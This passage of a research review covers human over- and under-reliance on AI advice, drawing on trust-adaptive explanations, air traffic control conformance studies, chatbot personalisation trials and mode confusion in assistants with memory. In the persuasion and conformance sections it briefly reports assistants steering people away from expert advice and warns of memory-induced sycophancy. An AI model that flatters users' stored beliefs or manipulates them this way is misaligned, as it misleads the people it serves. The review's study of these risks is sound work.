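The last experiment replaced the simulated adviser with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The model answered each science question ten times, giving its reasoning each time. The most common answer became the advice, and its share of the ten became the confidence score. Supporting explanations used the reasoning from one of the majority answers, and counter-explanations used the reasoning from an attempt that reached the other answer. Each group had 30 people.

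| Measure | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are large improvements, although highly trusting people still switched to the model's answer in 42% of the cases where they had disagreed with it and the model was wrong. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from adapting to trust. The model could offer a counter-explanation only if at least one of its ten attempts had reached the other answer. A model is more likely to be wrong when its attempts disagree, so the counter-explanation also served as a warning that might help people at any level of trust.

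### Predicting trust without asking

Real assistants seldom get a rating after every answer, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict the ratings from the interaction history. They tuned five methods on 45 sessions and tested them on another 30, containing 900 interactions. The simplest method used the AI's accuracy over the last five problems. Another took the AI's accuracy so far and subtracted the accuracy of the user's own first answers. A third kept a running score, τ, between −1 and 1:

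τ*t* = *r*(2*a**t* − 1) + (1 − *r*)τ*t*−1

Here *a* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *r* sets how quickly old results lose weight. If *r* were 0.3, a score of 0.5 would rise to 0.65 after a right answer and fall to 0.05 after a wrong one. The fourth method weighted each result by the AI's confidence, so that a mistake made with high confidence lowered trust more than one made with low confidence. The fifth was a linear regression that predicted the change in trust after each problem.

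| Method | Correlation with ratings | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on the last five problems | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.458 |
| AI's accuracy minus the user's | 0.248 | 0.382 | 0.500 |
| Running score | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.447 |
| Running score weighted by confidence | 0.430 | 0.486 | 0.423 |
| Linear regression | 0.509 | 0.392 | 0.498 |

The F1 score combines the share of a method's flagged moments that are real with the share of real moments that it flags. A perfect method scores 1. With a score of 0.5, half of a method's flags might be false alarms, and it might miss half of the real moments. Even the best correlation, 0.509, accounts for only about 26% of the variation in the ratings.

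These results matter more for a real product than the successful experiments do, because all the benefits described so far depended on trust ratings that people had just given. With predictions this poor, an assistant would give supporting arguments to many people who did not need them, much like the constant explanations that made doctors less accurate. It would also miss many people who did need them. Nobody in these experiments received explanations chosen from predicted trust, so it is unknown whether any benefit would remain.

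A product would usually have even less information. The first four methods all require data on whether the AI was right, and one also requires the user's own first answer, but most chat logs contain neither. The four methods also don't use the user's response to the advice, such as whether they accepted it and how long they took. The adviser's track record is not enough to determine a person's trust, but a richer record of the user's behaviour might work better.

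### What a product could use instead

An assistant could instead ask users to rate their trust now and then. Asking did little harm in the laboratory, where people who rated their trust after every problem made 61.9% of their decisions correctly, compared with 60.2% for people who never rated it. But occasional ratings would miss the rises and falls in between. They would also be harder to interpret, because the participants knew whether the AI had been right before they rated their trust, and chatbot users often do not. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when its reasoning was flawed. An assistant that repeats a user's stored beliefs could therefore receive high ratings even when those beliefs are wrong.

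Srinivasan and Thomason suggest having a language model estimate trust from the conversation. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) has a model do this from a log of messages and actions, but the users are simulated, so the ratings cannot show how real people felt. Conversation may also add little. In *Words or Deeds?* (2026), eight language models predicted whether people would cooperate with an AI agent in a game. Past decisions separated cooperation from defection well, and adding the dialogue brought no detectable gain. When people had said what they would do, the dialogue raised the models' accuracy from 76% to 95% if they kept their word, but lowered it from 65% to 17% if they did not. The models took people's statements too literally. A model that reads "thanks, I'll check that" might likewise conclude that the user will check.

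An assistant could also estimate a user's trust from bodily signals, though few people would want a writing assistant to film their face for this purpose. *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) predicted trust from facial images and skin conductance. Its predictions were better with signals from three to six seconds before a decision than with signals from the final three seconds.

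Detecting over-reliance directly may be more practical than tracking trust. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting of 77 people who used a chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. They planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and checked how many remained in each person's final work. People with low over-reliance read the task carefully at the start and edited what they pasted. People with high over-reliance skipped the initial reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's answer.

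Some of the people who over-relied heavily hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted the error, so a follow-up question is not a reliable sign that someone is checking. Collecting this data required a browser extension that also recorded what people did outside the chat window, which is missing from an ordinary chat log. The patterns are correlations found after the tasks ended, and Liu and colleagues present them as a step towards detecting over-reliance as it happens.

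### Do explanations help everyone?

Without a dependable estimate of trust, a designer has to choose what to show all users. Showing only a recommendation is a poor choice if people cannot judge it. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports a diabetes meal-planning task in which right and wrong advice changed participants' minds about equally often. Participants who started with the right answer abandoned it 46% of the time after wrong advice, and those who started with a wrong answer corrected it 42% of the time after right advice.

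Adding an AI-written explanation can make this worse. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check details that an AI had extracted from science articles, 70% of which were correct. To help them check, one group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the last had an explanation written by a language model. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but this hides a big difference in the kind of mistake people made. With *p* for the share of answers that are right and *o* for over-reliance, as before:

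agreement − accuracy = (1 − *p*)(2*o* − 1)

This follows because agreement and accuracy both count the right answers that people accept, and differ only in how they count the wrong ones. Solving it for each group gives approximate rates for both mistakes:

| Help with checking | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Time per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 26% | 9% | 45.8 s |
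| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | 19% | 16% | 33.0 s |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 59% | 2% | 25.4 s |

People given explanations accepted nearly every right answer and more than half of the wrong ones. They rated their trust in the AI at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people given the full article. An assistant that explains itself to regain a user's trust may therefore have to watch for too much trust soon afterwards.

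The result probably overstates how dangerous explanations are in general. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Participants who believed they were reading an independent check had good reason to trust it.

Other experiments found smaller effects. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. Explanations raised their acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but the share of wrong advice they overrode hardly changed, from 40.0% to 37.7%. The AI was right 75% of the time, so people made better decisions by agreeing with it more often, though they were no better at recognising wrong advice.

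Some researchers treat this kind of increase as a success in itself. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for the AI to reach another conclusion. The version that gave a range of values instead of a single value significantly increased reliance, which the paper counts as a gain in trust. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), however, full explanations of a program's decisions lowered trust compared with none, perhaps because they were too long or complex.

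### Arguments on both sides

If one-sided explanations persuade too well, an assistant could give everyone the case for and against its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for most of their participants. Each condition had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong.

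| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, the full reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong as well as the two-sided explanation did, although they conclude that only the two-sided explanation really helped. The full reasoning made people accept more right answers, whereas the two-sided explanation also made them accept fewer wrong ones. That makes the two-sided version the better choice where mistakes have serious consequences. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so the fall from 54.2% to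 46.9% could easily be due to chance. People also saw only eight problems, and the constant counter-explanations in *Adjust for Trust* suggest that the effect may fade over a longer session.

Asking users which explanations they like would not help a designer choose between them. When people in this experiment found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of its answers and their judgments were correct 55.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. An assistant that learned from "was this helpful?" clicks would tend to show more of the explanations with which people accept answers without noticing the mistakes.

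It may be better to adapt explanations to how well the user knows the subject. People who said they knew the answer immediately judged 80.0% of answers correctly with no explanation and 61.5% with arguments on both sides. But people who thought they might be able to solve the problem with more time judged 47.4% correctly with no explanation and 64.0% with both sides. These subgroups are small, but users can indicate with one click whether they know the answer, before the AI's advice can influence them.

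### Evidence instead of arguments

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when Irons and colleagues showed them three paragraphs, which did not recommend a decision and saved time compared with the full article. But people also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the three paragraphs sometimes left out the relevant fact. When answers combined several facts, people were most accurate with the full article.

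Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check with an AI's verdict and two source documents. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and some saw neither. Neither explanation significantly changed how often people used the AI's verdict. They used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 35.5% with neither. Participants said they relied most on the documents, and Warren and colleagues think access to the documents made up for differences between the explanations.

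The explanations led people to read less. Of those who saw an explanation, 55% to 57% opened every document, compared with 83% of those who saw none. This may be harmless when the explanation summarises the documents accurately, but when it does not, people are less likely to catch the error. The position of the evidence also matters. Nearly everyone opened at least one of these documents, which were one click away on the same screen, whereas only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources in earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite. To encourage users to check an answer, an assistant would do better to quote the relevant passage beside it than to put a link underneath.

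## Matching advice to a person's own way of working

An assistant can also use its record of a person to shape its advice, recommending what the person would probably have done anyway. Researchers call the closeness of this match conformance. Someone who recognises their own solution may need little explanation, because they already know the reasoning behind it. They may also accept it without checking, which is dangerous if the assistant has copied their mistakes.

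Most of the direct evidence comes from air traffic control. A conflict occurs when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other, typically within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The controller can turn one or both aircraft left or right, and send one in front of or behind the other. Several of these solutions are usually safe, so two good controllers may prefer different ones.

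### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The European project MUFASA tested whether air traffic controllers would accept advice from a machine that solved conflicts exactly as they did. Because no such machine existed, the researchers faked one. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes how 16 controllers in Ireland first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulations. About three weeks later, they saw the same traffic again, disguised by rotating it and renaming the exit points, along with what they believed was automated advice. Half of the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but workable one.

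Controllers accepted 75.0% of the replays of their own solutions and 56.6% of the replays of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own (4.9 seconds versus 5.9). All the advice was workable, so matching it to the controller's own solutions reduced the rejection of workable advice from 43.4% to 25.0%. Without any wrong advice, the experiment could not test how matching affects over-reliance.

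The amount of traffic had almost as large an effect. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones, probably because time pressure kept them from evaluating it fully.

The researchers had not expected controllers to reject their own solutions a quarter of the time. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied 14 controllers and trainees in Sweden to find out why. The possible explanations were that controllers were inconsistent, that they distrusted machines, or that they could not see from the display why the advice made sense.

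Inconsistency seems the most likely explanation. Each person solved the same conflict four times. Seven always turned one aircraft to pass behind the other, four always turned it to pass in front, and three did each twice. Across the MUFASA experiments, Westin found that controllers were fairly consistent about such broad strategies, but not about whether to turn left or right, or by how many degrees. An exact replay of a controller's past solution can therefore differ from what the same controller would do today.

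Five experienced controllers showed little sign of bias against machines. They accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, some labelled as a human's and some as a machine's, but they rated the "human" solutions as slightly safer and closer to their own, although the solutions were identical. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a similar result with radiologists, who rated identical advice lower when it was labelled as AI but relied on it just as much. Some of the Swedish controllers also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

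### The MAHALO experiment

A later project, MAHALO, generated new advice instead of replaying old solutions. Its main report, *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022), analyses results from 32 controllers: 18 in Italy, with an average of 21 years' experience, and 14 in Sweden, with an average of 17. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, in six traffic scenarios repeated six times each. The controllers returned after six weeks in Italy or four in Sweden to supervise an AI agent that managed routine traffic and suggested a turn when two aircraft were in conflict.

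The suggestion followed the controller's own pattern, the average pattern of the group, or an optimised solution. The optimised solution came from a model trained to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes, without regard to anyone's preferences. Each kind of advice appeared at three levels of transparency:

- Low transparency showed only a line for the suggested heading.
- Medium transparency added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict.
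- High transparency also added a written explanation, including how far apart the aircraft would pass.

Each controller saw all nine combinations in two conflicts, one where the aircraft's paths met at 68 degrees and one where they met at 134 degrees, for a total of 18 runs. Controllers could accept the advice, change the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. In Sweden they could also reject the advice and deal with the other aircraft instead. They then rated how much they agreed with the advice, how closely it matched their own solution and how well they understood it.

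The results differed by site and by conflict. The last column gives the average difference, in nautical miles (nm), between the advice's target separation and the separation the controller achieved.

| Site and conflict | Highest agreement | Change to the planned separation |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Optimised, ahead of personal and group | Optimised 0.54 nm, group 1.52 nm, personal 1.62 nm |
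| Italy, 134° | No significant overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68° | Personal and optimised, ahead of group | Personal 0.70 nm, group 1.45 nm, optimised 2.02 nm |
| Sweden, 134° | Personal and group, ahead of optimised | Significantly larger for optimised than for the others |

Controllers in Sweden also responded faster to personal than to group advice in the 68-degree conflict. In Italy, workload in the 134-degree conflict tended to be lowest with personal advice. But personal advice never received significantly higher agreement than both alternatives. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes such a system more acceptable. The project summary in CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation* concludes that conformance mattered, but not always in the same direction. This more cautious conclusion fits these results better.

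The Italian controllers preferred the optimised advice, but they may still have wanted advice that resembled their own work. In the same conflict, they rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solution than the personal advice was, significantly so at low transparency. In all three cases where agreement differed, controllers agreed most with the advice they considered most like their own. They gave both ratings at the same moment, so one may have influenced the other, but it seems that the "personal" advice was often a poor likeness of their own solutions.

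The optimised advice also followed a different style of control at each site, and one of the two happened to suit the people who received it. In Italy the advice came early, involved a small turn of about 15 degrees and aimed for a separation of 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles. In Sweden it came later and aimed for more than 10 nautical miles.

### Why more detail lowered agreement

Showing controllers more of the reasoning behind advice had no significant main effect on how they responded to it. The researchers had expected better responses, but the trend was in the opposite direction. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, more detail raised agreement with group advice but lowered agreement with personal and optimised advice.

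The likely reason is that the detail concerned separation distance, on which controllers have their own preferences. A controller might like to keep aircraft 10 nautical miles apart but receive advice that would bring them within 7. It is hard to tell from a line on the screen how close the aircraft will pass. When the text gives the distance, the controller can see that it is shorter than they like and change the heading.

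To test this explanation, Westin and colleagues split the controllers at each site into two groups by how close their usual margins were to the optimised advice. In the Italian 134-degree conflict at high transparency, the closer group typically left the planned separation unchanged, while the more distant group changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. In the 68-degree conflict, however, the more distant group agreed more with the optimised advice at low transparency. At high transparency the closer group agreed more, though that difference was not significant.

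These groups had only seven or nine people each. Seven measures, three levels of transparency and two conflicts at two sites gave 84 possible comparisons. About four would be significant by chance, but eleven were, so the pattern is probably real, though any single result could be due to chance.

A company choosing between these displays by acceptance rate would probably have removed the explanation, even though it helped controllers notice when advice departed from their preferences. According to CORDIS, transparency should raise acceptance of good advice and lower acceptance of poor advice. MAHALO could not test this because it included no deliberately poor advice, and advice that departs from a controller's preferences is not necessarily wrong.

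### Too few examples for a personal model

The MAHALO researchers based each controller's personal advice on patterns they found in that controller's solutions, rather than on a trained model. They had planned to train a neural network on each controller's solutions, using images of the traffic as input and classes of turn as output, such as turning aircraft A by 11 to 15 degrees to the right. With only 36 conflicts per person, and six repetitions of each scenario, these personal networks were unstable and inaccurate. But the researchers had enough data to train the group models, which used 720 solutions in Italy and 1,296 in Sweden.

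More data would not have fully solved the problem, because a model cannot learn a stable preference from a controller who has none. A few controllers did nearly the same thing every time, but most varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how far apart they kept the two. In an earlier experiment that Westin and colleagues describe, Van Rooijen and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 12 novices. These personal networks predicted the novices' solutions better than a group model did, and worked best for novices who solved conflicts consistently.

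An everyday assistant may have the same difficulty despite a much longer record, because the number of comparable decisions matters more than the total number of messages. Someone who has sent it 5,000 messages may have made the same kind of decision only a handful of times, under different circumstances and with different goals.

A single setting is easier to personalise than a whole solution. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which draws on MAHALO and a related project, recommends personalising the separation distance. This is one number, so all 36 conflicts can contribute to the estimate, and the controller can correct it directly. The system can then look for the most efficient solution that keeps to the controller's preferred distance, without also copying their choice of aircraft and direction.

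The same guidelines advise developers to collect data over a long period and to involve users in deciding what the model should capture. They also warn that a model that imitates one controller may perform worse than the system should, so developers should test it against performance targets even when the controller is consistent. The system should be able to explain why its advice differs from the controller's preference when it does.

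### Less explanation or less checking?

Westin and colleagues suggest that personalised systems may need less transparency. Cocchioni and colleagues go further and argue that transparency is not always necessary as long as the system is effective. Their argument is reasonable for a controller who has already worked out the same solution, since an explanation would only repeat the controller's own reasoning. But systems sometimes fail, and a controller who sees only a familiar-looking heading is less likely to notice.

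None of the experiments can distinguish a person who needs less explanation from one who checks less. Both would respond faster and accept more often, as controllers did with replays of their own solutions. To tell them apart, researchers could add a third aircraft that makes a controller's usual solution unsafe, then compare how often controllers catch this error with how often they catch an equally obvious one in a colleague's style. If they miss more errors in their own style, conformance has reduced checking.

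Until someone runs such a test, designers have reason to be careful. Westin warns that conformance can increase trust and acceptance regardless of how well a system performs. It may also make people less flexible. MAHALO's advice always involved turning one aircraft, although some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. CORDIS notes that advice like this can steer people towards one way of solving the problem. Controllers who resist must still do the extra work of comparing the advice with their own plan.

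The Swedish follow-up to MUFASA proposed using conformance as a temporary aid. A new system would begin by giving advice close to the controller's own style, then gradually introduce better solutions as the controller came to trust it. This might keep people from rejecting a good system in its first months, before they learn what it can do. However, the early trust would come from similarity, which is no evidence that the later, unfamiliar advice is better, so the controller would still need a way to judge that advice.

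### Personalised replies from a chatbot

Chatbots often personalise how they present advice but not the advice itself, for example by explaining inflation to a keen cook through the price of ingredients. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested whether this kind of personalisation makes people more likely to follow an assistant against expert advice.

The researchers told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city that planned to build an automated flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

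The assistant used the same arguments with everyone but presented them in four ways. It explained them with or without drawing on the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and in either a neutral tone or a warm one with greetings, praise and emojis. Participants noticed both differences, but neither significantly affected how much they trusted the assistant.

Neither form of personalisation significantly affected reliance. In every condition, between 54% and 60% of the people who had initially approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had initially rejected it switched to approving it. About 70 people in each condition had initially approved the budget, so the experiment could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Even so, personalisation was clearly not needed to make people abandon expert advice, since the plain assistant already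 led many to do so.

Confidence in the experts fell most with the neutral assistant that did not mention the participant's background. Adding either personal references or warmth reduced the fall by about 7 points. Adding both reduced it by about 4 points, which was not a significant difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references may have diluted the arguments, since they made answers about 21 words longer without adding anything relevant to the budget. The references may also have sounded out of place in a neutral tone.

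The scenario had no correct answer, so these figures measure influence rather than over-reliance. The decision also had no consequences for the participants, who knew that the city was fictional. The assistant had only a few facts from a questionnaire, far fewer than a chatbot might collect over months of conversation.

### Does personalisation make a model more persuasive?

Other trials have given mixed results. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 debated political topics with people and, when it had personal information about them, persuaded them better than human opponents did. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts this trial with other large studies that found little benefit from tailoring over a strong generic prompt. The results may differ partly because a model free to tailor its reply can choose different arguments for different people,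 whereas Yazan and colleagues kept the arguments fixed.

The apparent effect of personalisation also depends on the comparison group. In three experiments on political persuasion by Lin and colleagues (2025), every participant received personalised replies, and personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy. When a fourth experiment added a group whose replies were not personalised, there was no significant difference between the two groups. A personalised assistant may therefore be persuasive for reasons other than personalisation.

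*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study with about 77,000 participants, found that personalisation had only a small effect on persuasion. The amount of information mattered more, and each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 percentage points. If the same holds for everyday advice, an assistant that uses its memory of a person to add relevant facts could persuade them more than one that only mentions their hobbies.

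Matching the content of advice to a person also seems to matter more than matching its presentation. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) found that people rated a model as more competent, trustworthy and persuasive when it shared their opinions, while a matching personality had a weaker effect. Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yang, Kagawa and Baba in which explanations based on a person's own decision criteria raised agreement with AI advice in two of three tasks. These results fit those from air traffic control, where the content was also matched. They also suggest that memory-induced sycophancy could make an assistant more trusted as well as less accurate.

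A Google DeepMind trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), came closer to everyday use. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot kept summaries of the earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. At the end, participants did an unrelated task, suggesting unusual uses for a household object. The AI offered ideas, some of them impossible, and participants believed their bonus depended partly on giving plausible ones.

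People who had used the version with memory accepted on average 0.48 more plausible ideas and 0.12 more impossible ones than those without personalisation. Only the increase in plausible ideas was significant, and it came from an exploratory analysis with no correction for the number of tests. Memory may therefore have increased the use of good advice without clearly increasing over-reliance, but the trial cannot rule out an equally large increase in the acceptance of impossible ideas, because the uncertainty range for that figure is about −0.3 to +0.5.

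In the first session, both personalised groups reported being less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation. The version with memory had no history to draw on yet, so its instructions to personalise may alone have made people less inclined to follow its advice.

### When acceptance is a good outcome

Suppose a person answers 100 questions, each with two options, and gets 60 right without help. An assistant that imitates them perfectly will agree with every answer, including the 40 wrong ones. They will probably accept all its advice and still get 60 right. Another assistant gets 75 right, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. It agrees with them only 55 times (45 when both are right and 10 when both are wrong), so it will seem a worse match. But if they always followed it, they would get 75 right. Neither the acceptance rate nor a count of disagreements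 would show that the imitator fails to improve their answers.

Accepting advice is good only when the advice is right, so matching a person's style is safest when several answers are equally good, as with two safe ways to separate aircraft. An assistant can lay out formulas the way a bookkeeper usually does, since any clear layout will work, but it should not choose a tax rule just because the bookkeeper usually applies it. If the right rule differs from the bookkeeper's habit, the assistant should point out and explain the difference, because that is when the bookkeeper is most likely to reject good advice.

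For personal decisions with no single right answer, a person may want an adviser who shares their values but not necessarily their conclusions. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people read replies from three AI advisers to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children. The researchers used a questionnaire to find which values each person put first. One adviser reasoned from those values and recommended the option they favoured, another recommended the same option for different reasons, and a third reasoned from the person's values but recommended the opposite.

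In 40% of choices about whom to ask for advice, people picked the adviser who shared their values but gave the opposite recommendation. They picked each of the others about 8 to 10 points less often. They may have wanted a challenge from someone who understood them. However, the questionnaire did not establish what each person would have decided, so some may have preferred this adviser because they agreed with its recommendation.

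The preference weakened when people considered using the same advisers for new tasks. More of them wanted no adviser as the AI's role grew, from 12% for consulting an adviser to 38% for letting it act on their behalf.

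## Keeping users aware of what the system is doing and remembering

Users have more to keep track of when an assistant adapts to them. If a program never changes, they need to learn what its signals mean only once. But when an adaptation policy determines who sees a warning, or a stored note alters an answer, the same screen can mean different things on different days.

### A warning that does not appear

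Suppose the assistant writes 100 spreadsheet formulas for the bookkeeper, and 10 of them are wrong. A checking program flags 17 as doubtful, including 8 of the wrong ones, and the assistant puts a warning above each. The bookkeeper examines those 17 carefully, corrects the 8 mistakes and accepts the other 83 formulas without much thought. Only 2 of the 83 are wrong, so she is right to treat a missing warning as a good sign. Her over-reliance is 20%, because she accepted 2 of the 10 wrong formulas.

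After a month, the policy classifies the user as careful because she has corrected every flagged mistake, and it hides the warnings to save her time. Of her next 100 formulas, 10 are again wrong. An unmarked formula now has a 10% chance of being wrong, up from 2.4%, but it looks the same as before. If she keeps accepting unmarked formulas, she accepts all 10 wrong ones, and her over-reliance rises to 100%. The assistant's accuracy and her habits have not changed, but a missing warning no longer means that the formula passed a check.

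She might even think the assistant has improved, since the warnings have stopped. The policy's mistake is unlikely to show up in her log either, because the log now contains a hundred quick acceptances and no corrections, just as it would if every formula had been right.

A warning can also be missing because the checking program failed to run. Automated driving researchers call a malfunction without an alert a "silent failure", and *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) investigates displays meant to help drivers cope with one.

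The assistant could remove the ambiguity by marking formulas "checked, no problem found" and stating when it has turned warnings off. But people may stop reading a label that appears on every formula, as they perhaps did with the constant counter-explanations in *Adjust for Trust*. One line at the top of the sheet showing the current warning setting would be less tiresome, though the bookkeeper would have to remember to check it.

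### Automation and awareness

Aviation and industrial researchers have studied how to keep people aware of what automated systems are doing for decades. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and lowered workload, but it reduced situation awareness and made people worse at coping when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when a machine went from analysing information to choosing or recommending an action. An AI assistant makes the same change when it goes from summarising tax rules to telling a bookkeeper which one to use.

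An earlier experiment in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) helps explain the loss. People made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide by themselves. They had noticed the facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Seeing all the information is therefore not enough for people to understand a situation well if the system has interpreted it for them.

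Doing more by hand can reduce awareness too. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes an experiment by Hainley and colleagues in which 13 people flew a simulated lunar lander. As they operated more of the controls themselves, their workload rose and their awareness fell. At busy moments they lost track of fuel, altitude and terrain.

These findings are compatible because they concern awareness of different things. Hainley and colleagues measured people's awareness of the flight, which automation gave them more time to follow. They may not have understood the autopilot any better. Similarly, a bookkeeper who no longer writes formulas may have more time to notice an odd payment, but less idea of how the assistant calculated the total.

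### Confusion about modes

Mode confusion occurs when a person acts as if a machine is in one mode while it is in another. In January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Its autopilot could control a descent by angle or by vertical speed, and pilots set both with the same knob. The investigators could not establish exactly what happened, but one of their main explanations was that the crew intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet per minute. The autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, where the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute.

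A chatbot also has modes, since it may have access to all of a user's past conversations, only those in one project, or none. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes people who assumed a model could remember earlier sessions when it could not. One asked it to repeat a message they had sent "earlier", and the model replied that it kept nothing between interactions. This mistake is fairly harmless because the user soon finds out.

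Long-term memory makes the opposite mistake possible, which is harder to notice. Suppose the bookkeeper doubts the assistant's choice of tax rule and opens a new chat for a second opinion. If the assistant has stored "uses the small-charity rule", it may choose the same rule again because of that note. She would think two independent answers had confirmed the rule, even though the second was partly based on the first.

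### Does more transparency help?

There is moderately encouraging evidence that transparency helps users stay aware of what a system is doing. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments from safety-critical fields, mostly military. Of the nine that measured situation awareness, some found that transparency improved it and the rest found no effect.

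The kind of information seems to matter. The review describes three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear control room operators. In the first, the automation reported which equipment had failed but not why, and awareness did not improve. In the second, it also reported why, and awareness improved. In the third, an automated agent ran the whole plant, and extra displays showed the agent's past and present activities. Awareness did not improve, and the operators detected fewer abnormal readings and verified less information, perhaps because the displays drew their attention away from the plant.

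Only two of the 17 experiments found that transparency increased workload, and the rest that measured and reported it found no change or a reduction. In one of the two, the increase came mainly from participants' ratings of physical demand, which the researchers attributed to having more text to read. A display can also save effort by showing something the operator would otherwise have to work out or remember.

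These results may not apply to a chat assistant. Twelve of the experiments used people without expertise in the job, often students, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The experiments compared displays that gave different amounts of information, so they do not show how people cope when a system changes the amount by itself. The policy in the armour game did change the amount, but Akash and colleagues did not measure whether players understood why.

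### Measuring awareness by asking questions

Researchers often measure awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They pause a simulation without notice, blank the screens, ask participants about the current situation and compare the answers with the simulator's records. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which needs fewer resources, people rate their own awareness.

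The two methods can give different results. In one experiment in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, transparency improved SAGAT scores but not SART self-ratings. The reviewers suggest that self-ratings may measure people's confidence in their awareness. A person with mode confusion would probably give a high rating, since they don't know that they are confused.

The pause-and-ask method would suit a chatbot with memory. Suppose the assistant has stored that the bookkeeper works for a charity. It has just used this note to choose a tax rule, and last week it turned off her warnings. Researchers pause her work, hide the conversation and settings, and ask:

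| Level of awareness | Question | Correct answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Did the last answer use anything from earlier conversations? | Yes, where she works | Log of retrieved notes |
| Perception | Are warnings on or off? | Off | Record of settings |
| Comprehension | Would the formula have been different without that information? | Yes | Repeat the request several times without the note |
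| Comprehension | Why was there no warning on the last formula? | The policy had turned warnings off | Log of the policy's decisions |
| Projection | If the next formula is doubtful, will you see a warning? | No | The policy's rule |
| Projection | If you ask about your household's taxes, will the assistant apply a charity's rules? | Depends on the assistant | Ask the question several times in a copy of the account |

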